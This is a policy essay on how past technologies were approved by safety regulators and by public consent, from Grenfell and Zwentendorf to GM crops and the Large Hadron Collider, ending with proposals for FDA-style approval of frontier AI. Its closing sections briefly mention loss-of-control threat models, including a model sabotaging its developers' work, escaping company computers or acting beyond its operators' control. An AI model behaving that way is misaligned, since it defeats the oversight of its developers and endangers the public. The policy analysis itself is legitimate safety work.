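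Legislators who write detailed rules before they have that experience can regulate the wrong machine. In 1865 the British Parliament was worried about steam engines of up to 14 tons that frightened horses and had already killed people. It limited them to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, and required somebody to walk ahead with a red flag. The law also applied to the one-ton motor cars that inventors built decades later, and Parliament did not raise the limit to 14 miles an hour until 1896. Some writers blame the law for Britain's slow start in making cars. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that such laws come from a reflex to demand new statutes and agencies for every invention from the printing press to generative AI. The steamboats are a fair counterexample, because passengers died each time regulation was delayed.

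### Grenfell Tower

Even a good building code doesn't protect people if the evidence behind an approval is false. On June 14, 2017, a fire that began in a fridge-freezer spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Builders had recently covered the tower with aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. A performance rule in English law required the outside walls of a building to "adequately resist the spread of fire", but the council's building inspectors had issued a completion certificate in 2016.

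The public inquiry into the fire published its final report in September 2024. It found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, had known since about 2005 that they burned far more dangerously when folded into the shape later used at Grenfell, and it kept this from the body that certified them. In 2014 Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a test wall and then left them out of its description of the test. The government knew from a 2001 test that similar panels burned violently, but it neither published the result nor tightened the rules. The inquiry also blamed the council's inspectors for failing to check the design properly.

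Grenfell is strong evidence that a safety standard is not enough. The rule was sound, and every stage from plan review to certificate took place. A vote on the cladding would not necessarily have saved the tower either. Residents had warned for years that their landlord neglected fire safety, and they deserved far more attention than they got. But they had no way of knowing how the panels had performed in laboratory tests, so Arconic's silence would have misled them just as it misled the certifiers.

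Warden (2026), in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, suggests a way to get such evidence earlier. In American aviation, staff can report safety incidents anonymously, and NASA searches the reports for dangerous patterns. Warden wants the same for software, with protection for whistleblowers. An engineer who saw a test go badly could then report it without risking their job, and regulators could use the report to write rules before a disaster happened.

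### Building codes for software and AI

The cybersecurity researcher Carl Landwehr develops the comparison most fully in *We Need a Building Code For Building Code*, published in Communications of the ACM. He compares the world's software to a medieval firetrap and security staff to firefighters. Companies, he says, keep hiring more security staff while developers keep writing vulnerable software. One of his examples is Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that went unnoticed for more than two years. The programmers did not check that a request for data stayed within the memory set aside for it.

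Automatic tools can find many mistakes of this kind, and some programming languages prevent them. Landwehr therefore proposes that software for things like self-driving cars should come with evidence that it is free of such mistakes. He would leave out any rule that only lengthy expert review could check, because there would never be enough reviewers. He also wants engineers to agree on the code before governments get involved, as the building trades did. Workshops have since tried to draft such codes for particular industries. *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda For Medical Device Software Security* (Landwehr, 2015) describes one for medical devices, and *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda for Power System Software Security* (Landwehr and Valdes, 2017) describes one for electricity networks.

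The main strength of Landwehr's proposal is its modesty. He admits it would not stop a determined, well-funded attacker. It would remove faults that programmers have understood for decades, just as the boiler code removed long-understood faults from boilers.

Modern AI fits his scheme less well because its behaviour emerges from training, and no engineer writes it line by line. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue in *When code isn't law* that this prevents anyone from directly specifying deep learning systems or auditing them against regulations, as inspectors do with older technologies. They would keep the expert agency but adapt it to this problem. The European Union's AI Act already relies on technical standards for much of its detail, some of which do not yet exist, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*.

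Inspectors can examine the people who build or operate a technology before they know how to examine the technology itself. In a talk reported by DataIQ, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson suggested licensing developers, as the state licenses architects, and also inspecting some of their products. Congress did something similar in 1852 when it required steamboat engineers to be licensed. The risk of losing a licence would give AI developers a reason not to hide bad test results, though the licence would not show that a particular system was safe.

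Other writers use the phrase "building code" for rules that have more in common with planning permission. In TRAILS's *A Building Code for Digital Infrastructures*, David Broniatowski and Joseph Simons compare social media platforms to casinos, which have no windows and make visitors walk past the gaming tables to get anywhere. They would prefer platforms to be closer to community centres. They want platforms to disclose how their design affects what spreads, and independent inspectors to check it, as building inspectors do. But a casino can pass every fire inspection, so a town that would rather have a community centre is choosing how its people should live, and engineers have no special authority to make that choice for them.

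### A structure nobody has built

Building codes do let an official approve a material they don't mention, if the applicant shows that it is at least as strong and fire-resistant as the materials it would replace. This procedure works for a new kind of brick but is much less useful for superintelligence, because there is no approved superintelligence to compare it with.

It would be easy to write a rule that the system must stay under its operators' control, just as a wall must resist fire for two hours, but nobody has a test for control like the furnace test for walls. An official who had to decide anyway could refuse every application until researchers invented one, which would amount to a prohibition on safety grounds. Or he could rely on his own judgment of safety, like the inspectors who had to decide whether lifeboats were "suitable".

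A third possibility is to approve small versions first and let developers scale them up as confidence grows, as engineers do. But a larger structure can fail in a way that smaller ones never did. When the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in Washington State in July 1940, it was one of the longest suspension bridges in the world and unusually slender. Its designers had followed accepted practice and allowed for the steady pressure of far stronger winds than it ever faced, but they had not considered that a moderate wind could make the deck twist. Four months after the bridge opened, the deck began to twist in a wind of about 40 miles an hour and then broke apart.

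The collapse killed a dog but no people, and engineers tested models of the replacement in a wind tunnel before they built it. *Governing Hyperobjects* describes AI regulation as combining radical uncertainty, global scale and "sprawling externalities", meaning harms that spread far beyond the people who make or use a system. London could write better rules after the fire of 1666 because most Londoners had survived and the rest of England had not burned. After a disaster caused by superintelligence, regulators could not count on most people surviving or on the damage being confined to one place.

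## Past technologies on which safety findings and public agreement parted

On June 23, 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued safety rules for *recombinant DNA*, a new technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. The same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, began hearings on whether to let Harvard do the riskier experiments there. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on them.

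### A citizens' panel in Cambridge

Biologists grew the spliced genes in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain would escape and spread a new disease. The NIH ranked experiments from P1 to P4 by how secure a laboratory they needed, and Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the university advertised a public meeting about the laboratory in a local paper's classified pages, without mentioning recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, gave the plan far more publicity.

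The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He chose residents, among them a public health nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor. In his letter naming the members (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained that he had decided against a panel of scientists because the dispute was between scientists and he would struggle to find any without a settled view. He had also decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutrals because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, which made safety the official ground for any restriction.

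The board heard 75 hours of testimony (Park and Thacher, *Dealing With Experts*, 1977). It concluded that nobody properly knew the risks or the advantages (*One city's concern*, The Economist), but it still recommended letting P3 work proceed, provided Harvard and MIT followed the NIH rules and some extra ones, such as checking whether altered organisms had escaped. In February 1977 the council wrote the board's conditions into law and banned P4 work. The universities also had to put laboratory technicians on their safety committees, according to the National Library of Medicine.

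In its final report the board wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". This treats consent as necessary, although Sullivan had asked only about health. The board had no way to poll the citizenry, so it had to use its own willingness, and then an elected council's vote, as a substitute. The board seems to have done its job well. The Harvard Crimson reported praise from both George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it.

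Cambridge's rules were only slightly stricter than the NIH's federal rules, according to Time's *Doomsday*, but David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade work he wanted to do and the NIH allowed. The epidemic that people had feared never came, and by October 1978 the NIH was about to relax its own rules. The Harvard Crimson (1978) suggested that Harvard might have spent its time and money on the new laboratory in vain.

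The rules did not drive the industry away either. Biogen, a gene-splicing company, chose Cambridge in 1980 partly because the political fight there was over. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, after 200 residents turned out to question it. It moved to Boston, met organised opposition there too, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. Scheffler argues that predictable local rules helped make greater Boston the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. But Biogen's advisers also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, so the history is better evidence that the rules did little harm than that they attracted companies.

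Biogen accepted inspections and fees but refused to let the city reconsider its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site. The council agreed to annual inspections instead. Biogen's refusal was reasonable from the company's point of view, but it made it harder for residents to withdraw their consent later.

### Austria's unopened reactor

On November 5, 1978, Austrians voted on whether to put into force a law that would allow the finished Zwentendorf nuclear plant, on the Danube upstream of Vienna, to start up. Voters in a referendum do not have to justify their choice, so they could reject the law because they thought the plant was dangerous or for any other reason.

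The government believed the plant was safe. In its 1977 report to parliament, the Bundeskanzleramt's *Regierungsbericht Kernenergie*, it cited about 1,000 detailed safety conditions that the plant had to meet. It conceded that a minimal risk remained and that Austria had no permanent solution for the spent fuel. It also wrote that a democratic state can make decisions effectively only when most people agree that they are right and necessary.

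In June 1978, four witnesses told the Austrian Parliament's trade committee that the plant's technical safety was absolutely assured, according to the committee's *Bericht des Handelsausschusses*. All four were directors of the company that owned the plant or heads of its supervisory board, so their agreement is weak evidence. The opposition wanted a reactor safety law, alarm plans and a complete arrangement for reprocessing and storing the fuel. The villages near one proposed waste site refused it, and Meadows recounts that Hungary, Egypt and China then declined to take the waste. Safety was therefore not fully settled when the public voted, even if the reactor itself was sound.

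The Zwentendorf plant lost by 1,606,308 votes to 1,576,839, or 50.47% to 49.53%, according to its website. It would have won if 14,735 of those who voted against it had voted for it.

It is hard to know what the voters meant. According to *1974–1978*, a page by Austria's museum of contemporary history (hdgö), Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and members of the opposition People's Party then campaigned harder against the plant. Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, attributes the narrow defeat mainly to the People's Party, which did not call on its many pro-nuclear supporters to vote yes. Turnout was 64%, and many people in the party's strongholds did not vote.

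In the regional results, Vorarlberg, the Austrian state furthest from Zwentendorf, voted 84.4% against the plant, a few years after a large campaign there against a planned reactor just across the Swiss border. Vienna, which is much closer and would have suffered far more from an accident, voted 55.4% in favour. The vote gave parliament clear authority to keep the plant shut, but it was poor evidence of how the people most exposed to the risk judged it.

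In December 1978 Austria's parliament unanimously banned producing energy by nuclear fission. The owners of the Zwentendorf plant kept it ready for years in the hope of a second referendum, and Bayer finds that public opinion moved in their favour. Leading politicians in both large parties had accepted that only another referendum could reverse the first. An attempt to arrange one failed in March 1985, and the owners began selling off the fuel and equipment. The plant had cost 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion, according to the Zwentendorf website. The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 ended any prospect of a reversal. Zwentendorf was a different type of reactor, with a containment building that Chernobyl lacked, so the disaster did not show that the voters had been right about the danger.

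The vote would have cost much less if the government had held it before building the plant. By the end of 1978 the owners had about 8.5 billion schillings invested in it, and voters could only accept the finished reactor or waste the money. Hansson's complaint about asking people to accept or reject a finished proposal applies almost perfectly here.

### European rules on modified crops

Austrian voters could reject the reactor without calling it unsafe, but for years a European Union member state could ban an approved genetically modified (GM) crop only by citing new evidence of a risk to health or the environment. EU bodies assessed safety for all member states together. Several governments whose voters disliked GM crops had very little new evidence to cite.

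In June 1999 five EU governments announced that they would block new approvals of genetically modified (GM) products, and the EU approved none for almost five years. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which grew GM crops for export, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's agreement on health measures allows a country to set its own level of protection, but the country must base restrictions on a scientific risk assessment and not delay approvals unduly.

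In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against the EU on most points in a dispute over GM products. It found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. It also ruled against bans by six countries, including Austria, because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed the same products and the bans were not based on a risk assessment of that kind. The six countries appealed to precaution, but the WTO agreement allows provisional measures only where the scientific evidence is insufficient, and the panel thought there was enough evidence to carry out a risk assessment. The panel expressly declined to decide whether GM food is safe, although people often describe the ruling as a finding that it is.

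The EU changed its law in 2015 so that governments could be more candid about why they ban genetically modified crops. Directive 2015/412 leaves the safety assessment with the European Food Safety Authority but lets each state refuse to allow an approved crop to be grown on its territory for other reasons, such as town and country planning, land use, farm policy or economic effects. These reasons must not conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk, so a state cannot use this law to ban a crop by disputing that assessment. A state may also cite "public policy", but only alongside another reason.

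A state can avoid giving reasons if it asks the company to leave its territory out of the application and the company does not object. By October 2015, 17 of the 28 EU member states had used a transitional version of this procedure for all or part of their territory, as had four regions, including Scotland. The main crop at issue was MON 810, a maize that makes its own insecticide, and the company did not object to the requests. Farmers in Spain and Portugal continued to grow it.

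The directive is probably the clearest example in law of treating public consent separately from safety. Biotechnology companies complained that it let politicians override science, but a government that refuses a crop to protect small organic farms does not contradict the scientists, because they were not asked to assess the effect on those farms. The directive covers only cultivation, so a country that bans the growing of GM maize must still allow the sale of approved GM products, and many of its cows eat imported GM soya.

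### Two conditions for editing embryos

In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The organisers could not make law, but laboratories and funders were likely to listen to them. They were most concerned about *germline* editing, which makes heritable changes to the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm. They wrote that it would be irresponsible to use it in patients until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence also requires both safety and public agreement.

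The safety condition was demanding but fairly clear. The editing tool CRISPR sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, and it may change only some of an embryo's cells. Researchers can measure how often each error occurs, though they would still have to agree on how many are too many.

The second condition was much harder to apply. The organisers did not specify whose society had to reach a consensus or how to recognise one. If a consensus requires nearly everyone, people who object on religious grounds to any research on embryos can prevent it indefinitely. If it requires only a majority, it amounts to an ordinary vote, which the world has no procedure for holding. Agreement could also depend on the use. Many people who would accept an edit to prevent a fatal childhood disease would reject one to make a child taller, even if both were equally safe.

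Later committees weakened the condition. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight, and it asked for continuing public participation, not consensus. An international commission in 2020 wanted countries to hold "extensive societal dialogue" before deciding whether to permit germline editing. This condition is much weaker than consensus, because a country could meet it and still permit germline editing when most people are opposed. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who had helped to organise the 2015 summit, defended the original condition and argued that societies should work towards consensus, not just collect opinions.

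In November 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced in China that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had already been born, to make them resistant to HIV. He had acted without establishing that the procedure was safe or waiting for public agreement. The parents had signed consent forms, but doctors already had a safe way to stop the father's HIV from infecting a child, and the edits had not produced the exact change he intended. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

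The organisers of a third summit, held in London in 2023, called heritable genome editing "unacceptable at this time" because safety standards had not been met and the public debate was unfinished. Legislation is the nearest thing to a measured consensus. In 2020 Baylis and colleagues found that, of the 96 countries with policies on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, 75 prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

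### Trinity and the Large Hadron Collider

The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, could not have asked the public about their first test without revealing the bomb. Some of their physicists had worried since 1942 that an explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn up the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it would not, because the heated air would lose energy by radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. On July 16, 1945, the team exploded the bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico.

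Häggström presents the Trinity test as having gone ahead despite remaining doubt about whether it would ignite the atmosphere. His broader point holds, because the people who made the decision relied on theory that nobody had tested at such temperatures. But they could not have read the report he quotes, in which three physicists found ignition very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because it is dated 1946, a year after the test. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that the physicist Arthur Compton had been ready to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth exceeded about three in a million, a story that Bethe dismissed. With a world population of 2.3 billion, a risk of that size would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

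The physicists were right that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere, but the test still hurt people. Radioactive dust fell on ranches and villages whose residents had received no warning, and the army evacuated nobody. In 1990 Congress set up a compensation scheme for people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests, but it excluded those near Trinity until 2025, eighty years after the explosion.

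The Large Hadron Collider, a ring-shaped particle accelerator near Geneva, raised a similar fear in peacetime. Critics thought its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, had 20 European member states in 2008, and their governments had approved and paid for the machine. Nobody asked the citizens of those countries, or anyone in the rest of the world, about the risk.

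CERN asked physicists to examine whether the Large Hadron Collider could endanger the Earth, and they published their main review in 2008. They compared the collider with cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly strike the atmosphere. A cosmic ray with an energy of about 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts hits a particle in the air as hard as particles from the collider's two beams hit each other at full power. The physicists estimated that the Earth had already survived as many such collisions as 100,000 colliders would produce over their working lives.

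This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth at almost the speed of light, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even the fast black holes. Astronomers can see such stars that are billions of years old, so dangerous black holes presumably don't form.

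Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg accepted that the argument was strong but pointed out, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), that any argument can contain a mistake. The total probability of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose experts calculate the risk of disaster as one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possible flaw adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the official figure. So for very small risks, the reliability of the experts can matter more than the number they calculate. Having several independent arguments helps, and CERN had at least two.

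Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued in several countries and lost every case. A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed one suit in September 2008 because the American contribution to the collider was too small to bring it under US environmental law, though she acknowledged that the debate concerned more people than physicists. In 2010 an appeals court added that a speculative fear did not give the plaintiff standing to sue. The same year, Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint because the woman who brought it had not explained coherently how the disaster would happen, and a general distrust of physics was not enough. Given the evidence, the courts were probably right to let the collider run, but they gave people outside CERN's member states no way to argue that they should have been consulted.

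### Asking the neighbours

In 1998 a Canadian government panel chaired by the former diplomat Blair Seaborn reported on a plan to bury nuclear waste deep in the rock of the Canadian Shield. After years of review, the panel gave nearly separate findings on safety and public support. It found that, for a plan at the conceptual stage, safety had been "on balance adequately demonstrated" from a technical perspective, but not from a social one. It also found no broad public support for the plan, and concluded that Canada should not adopt it in its current form.

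Parliament responded in 2002 with a law under which the waste producers set up a new organisation to start again. From 2010 it invited communities to volunteer as hosts, and 22 came forward. In 2024 the council of Ignace, a small town in Ontario, voted to accept the site, and so did the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, in whose territory it lies. The federal regulator still has to decide whether the site is safe, so both communities consented before the detailed safety case. In return, Ignace expects about C$170 million over some 80 years, which could be fair payment for a burden or pressure on a poor town. Another First Nation, Eagle Lake, went to court to argue that the organisation had wrongly denied it a say.

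In Sweden, by contrast, the experts disagreed. In the 1990s the country's nuclear waste company gave up on two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, after residents voted against hosting a waste store. It then chose a site in Östhammar, which already had a nuclear plant. In January 2018 the radiation safety authority recommended approval, but an environmental court advised the government to refuse permission unless the company produced better evidence that its copper canisters would not corrode. Östhammar's council voted 38–7 in favour in October 2020, and the government approved the store in January 2022. The council's vote showed that the municipality was willing to host the store, but it could not settle whether the canisters would corrode.

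Harvard's planned geoengineering experiment, SCoPEx, failed to win consent even though it posed almost no direct physical danger. The scientists wanted to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. They compared the amount to what an airliner emits in about a minute. They planned only an equipment test for June 2021, in northern Sweden, with no dust released.

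The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology the experiment might lead to was too dangerous to develop. Harvard's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had engaged with the Swedish public, and the Swedish Space Corporation called it off. Harvard ended the project in March 2024. A safety review of the two-kilogram release could not have resolved the objection, because the Council was worried about a later decision to dim sunlight worldwide. It is debatable whether that worry is a reason to stop a small experiment, since people deciding about the technology later would want to know what it does.

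Asking first also put the scientists at a disadvantage. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico without asking anyone. The Mexican government learned of the release only afterwards and then announced a ban.

### Patterns, and how far to trust them

Public approval did not persuade a government in any of these cases to allow something its safety regulator had firmly rejected. The public either added conditions, as in Cambridge, or refused what officials thought safe, as in Austria. Sweden comes closest to an exception, but its radiation authority was in favour.

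People also tended to express their objections in terms the law recognised. European governments described unpopular crops as hazardous while hazard was the only valid reason to ban them, and most no longer had to once the law allowed other reasons. Opponents of the collider had to argue that it might create dangerous black holes because no court would hear a complaint about consent alone. A state that accepts only safety arguments should therefore expect some bad ones from people whose real complaint is that they were not consulted.

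Timing greatly affected the cost. Cambridge intervened before Harvard had finished its laboratory, and Canada did so before anyone had chosen a site, so both could still change the plans. Austria had already completed its reactor, so it could only open it or leave it shut.

The cases behind these patterns were chosen because the two grounds conflicted, so they cannot show how often that happens or which ground usually prevails. For most technologies, such as lifts or contact lenses, regulators and the public agree. The list also cannot include a gamble that destroyed the world, because nobody would be alive to read about it if the physicists had been wrong about Trinity or the collider.

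## Treating frontier AI as a product that needs approval

An American company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new painkiller, but it can release a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) without anyone's permission. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, complains that the United States has more rules for sandwiches than for superintelligence. He and several others want developers to show that a model is safe enough before they release it, as makers of drugs and aircraft must.

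### What developers would have to show

Tegmark argued for an "FDA for AI" in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a late-2025 debate hosted by Liron Shapira. Ball objected that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and that a plausible definition might also ban a harmless system that was better than people at mathematics, law and coding. Tegmark answered that the law need not mention superintelligence. It would list harms that society will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. A company would have to show, with numbers, that its system was unlikely to cause them, and independent experts with no money at stake would weigh the harms against the benefits.

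Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system, no longer a ban. It is also a weaker demand than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, because the experts could approve a system that most people did not want. Tegmark thinks licensing would change companies' incentives. By his rough estimate, the leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on clinical trials. Drug companies spend that money because they can't sell a drug until its trials succeed.

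Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to a similar position more slowly. In 2023 and 2024 he thought detailed rules would probably miss the real dangers, so he favoured laws that only made companies disclose their safety practices. In June 2026 he wrote that the risks had arrived. His main evidence was that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. He wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory tests by a qualified third party and the government able to block or reverse a release. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

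Anthropic's framework, published at the same time, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It names four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The financial thresholds exempt small companies, but they would also exempt a laboratory with no revenue and a research budget of $900 million, however dangerous its model.

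By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as release. Under the plan described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company. Companies might also have to wait a set period before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait. The law would also moderate how fast the whole industry advanced. This goes beyond product safety, since no drug agency limits how quickly drugs may improve.

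| Proposal | Models covered | Harms tested | Who judges | What the state could block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2025 | Any that plausible experts think could cause harm | A list of unacceptable harms, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control | Independent experts with no financial interest | Release, and the building of superintelligence that nobody can control |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations, from companies above the financial thresholds | Biological, cyber, loss of control, automated AI research | A public agency or authorised private evaluators | Release |
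| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier models | Biological, cyber, loss of control, other national security risks | Public agencies or licensed private evaluators | Release, internal use and training |

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, asks for safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear reactors or airliners. That is a sensible minimum, because a reactor accident or a plane crash would kill far fewer people than the catastrophes that AI developers warn about. But a safety case can be detailed without being convincing. Engineers find an airliner's safety case persuasive because they understand what each part does and how it can fail. A developer could write an equally long safety case for a model that nobody understood, and the regulator would learn much less from it.

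### Tegmark and Ball on an FDA for AI

Ball argued that regulators do not normally ask anyone to prove a negative. The FAA asks manufacturers for positive statements about an aircraft's parts, such as the chemistry of its turbine blades, and about how they manage risk. It does not demand proof that the aircraft will never crash. Tegmark replied that these details all support a more general claim, such as how many hours the aircraft will fly between failures, and that companies may choose how to support that claim.

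Each of them described half of the process. The FAA does set targets for failures that would destroy an aircraft, but engineers can show that a design meets those targets only because they know how its parts behave and combine. Nobody can yet do the same for a neural network. Tegmark also overstated the law when he said it requires reactor companies to show a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years. That figure has only ever been a benchmark.

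A general-purpose model has no single use to test, so Ball thought the state should regulate its uses instead. A sandwich shop may order its ham by computer, and the state inspects the shop but not the computer. To prevent biological attacks, he would require DNA manufacturers to screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences, a policy he worked on in the Trump administration. Tegmark imagined an AI laboratory across the street from the sandwich shop that could develop superintelligence and release it without meeting any safety standard.

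A regulator could test a chatbot for a particular harm, though Ball is right that it could never test everything people might do with one. For example, evaluators could give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets in planning a simulated attack. DNA screening is worth having in any case, but it works only where an attacker has to buy something physical, so it would not stop a system that escaped its operators' control and did all its damage through computers.

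Ball also thought that standards need experience first. He said that when a new technology appears in the United States, people usually build it, spread it through the economy and sue when it hurts them. Engineers and companies then work out standards, and the government eventually makes some of them law. He expected this to take a decade or more for general AI models, and warned that officials who skip the early steps write unrealistic and burdensome rules. Tegmark accepted that this approach had worked for cars, which got seat belts and speed limits after many people had died. He thought it didn't work for technologies where even one mistake would be too many, such as hydrogen bombs, which private citizens aren't allowed to buy in the first place.

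Experience can also come from weaker models. Amodei changed his mind after seeing what existing systems could do to computer security, without waiting for a catastrophe. Learning from weaker models works for dangers that appear early and grow, but it would fail for a danger that appeared only in a much more capable system. Similarly, experience with sturdier bridges had not prepared engineers for the twisting of the unusually slender Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

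Ball used the FDA as an example of what can go wrong. He said that it tests drugs on large groups and looks at average results because its founders assumed that a disease is much the same in everyone. Scientists now know that one patient's cancer can differ greatly from another's and may need a treatment designed for that patient alone. But the companies that run large trials benefit from them, so the system is hard to change. When Tegmark asked whether he would therefore close the FDA, Ball said that it needed "deep, deep and profound reform". The need for such reform is a reason to give an AI regulator rules that expire unless legislators renew them, but hardly a reason to have no regulator.

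Ball was more worried about what a broad regulator would do with its power. He would not support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model would take over the world, but he would not fear the result, because he expected the justices to clear a typical model 9–0. He would fear a panel of union representatives and other interested parties who could also ask whether the model might eliminate jobs. The panel might reject a system that would do a great deal of good, and established businesses could use the panel to keep out competitors.

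Tegmark agreed that this could happen and said he would be happy to begin with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its system will not overthrow the US government. Amodei limits his June proposal to four named risks for much the same reason. A short list protects developers from a regulator that keeps finding new objections, but it leaves out the economic obsolescence and loss of dignity that troubled many of the Statement's signatories. Those may be good reasons for a legislature to restrict AI after an open debate. But an agency that blocked a model to save jobs while calling it unsafe would be misusing safety rules, as several European governments did with modified crops.

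Ball also worried that a ban would create a monopoly. He argued that scientists cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt some approved group. His nightmare is a society in which a few people control the technology and most others have little power, and he thinks licensing makes it more likely. Tegmark's agency would avoid a monopoly if any company that met the standard could get approval and more than one company got it.

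For ordinary harms, Ball preferred to rely on the courts. He thought a company should be free to release a new technology unless it behaves with gross negligence or reckless disregard, and people it injures can sue. He said several people had already sued AI companies over physical harm involving chatbots, and he expected the companies to lose some of those cases. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball conceded the point, saying that if a model helped somebody cause a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still recover only a small part of their losses. He called extreme risks a classic case for public policy that goes beyond liability.

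This concession removes much of the disagreement in principle. The remaining disagreement is mostly about probability. Ball put the chance that AI systems take control of the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark thought it more than 90% likely that people would lose control if governments continued to require nothing like FDA approval. The estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000, though the two events are not quite the same.

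Even Ball's estimate is high by the standards of safety regulation. A 0.01% chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and it is a hundred times the one-in-a-million risk that Häggström found hard to accept for a single AI product. Ball's figure covers the whole future of AI, and he meant it loosely, so no regulator could apply it to one model. But it is hard to argue that a risk of this size is too small to regulate. Ball's better arguments are that regulators would do the job badly and that people would die because of the delay. Carlsmith also counts delay as a real drawback.

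### Where the product model fits badly

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the government licenses a product based partly on the results of required experiments. They give several reasons to doubt that a simple version of it would suit frontier AI.

One difficulty is that the product is hard to define. The pill a patient swallows contains the same molecule the FDA approved, but a developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and another company may retrain it for a new purpose or connect it to a bank account. The regulator would never finish if it had to approve every change, but if changes needed no approval, a company could get a limited version approved and then add dangerous abilities. Carpenter and Ezell also note that several companies may share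 the work of building and running a system, that harm may spread from one person to another, and that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the dangers. They don't rule out approval, and they think governments could learn from lighter kinds of AI regulation while researchers improve the tests.

Regulators approve a drug before it is sold, but for AI that may be too late. An unsold drug in a warehouse harms no one, whereas a company's own staff may use a new model for months before customers see it, to write code or to speed up AI research. During that time the model could sabotage their work, escape from the company's computers or be stolen. A company might even decide that its best model was worth more for internal research than as a product, and never apply to sell it.

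Amodei's November plan is meant to close this gap by extending the blocking power to training and internal use. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to a House bill after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

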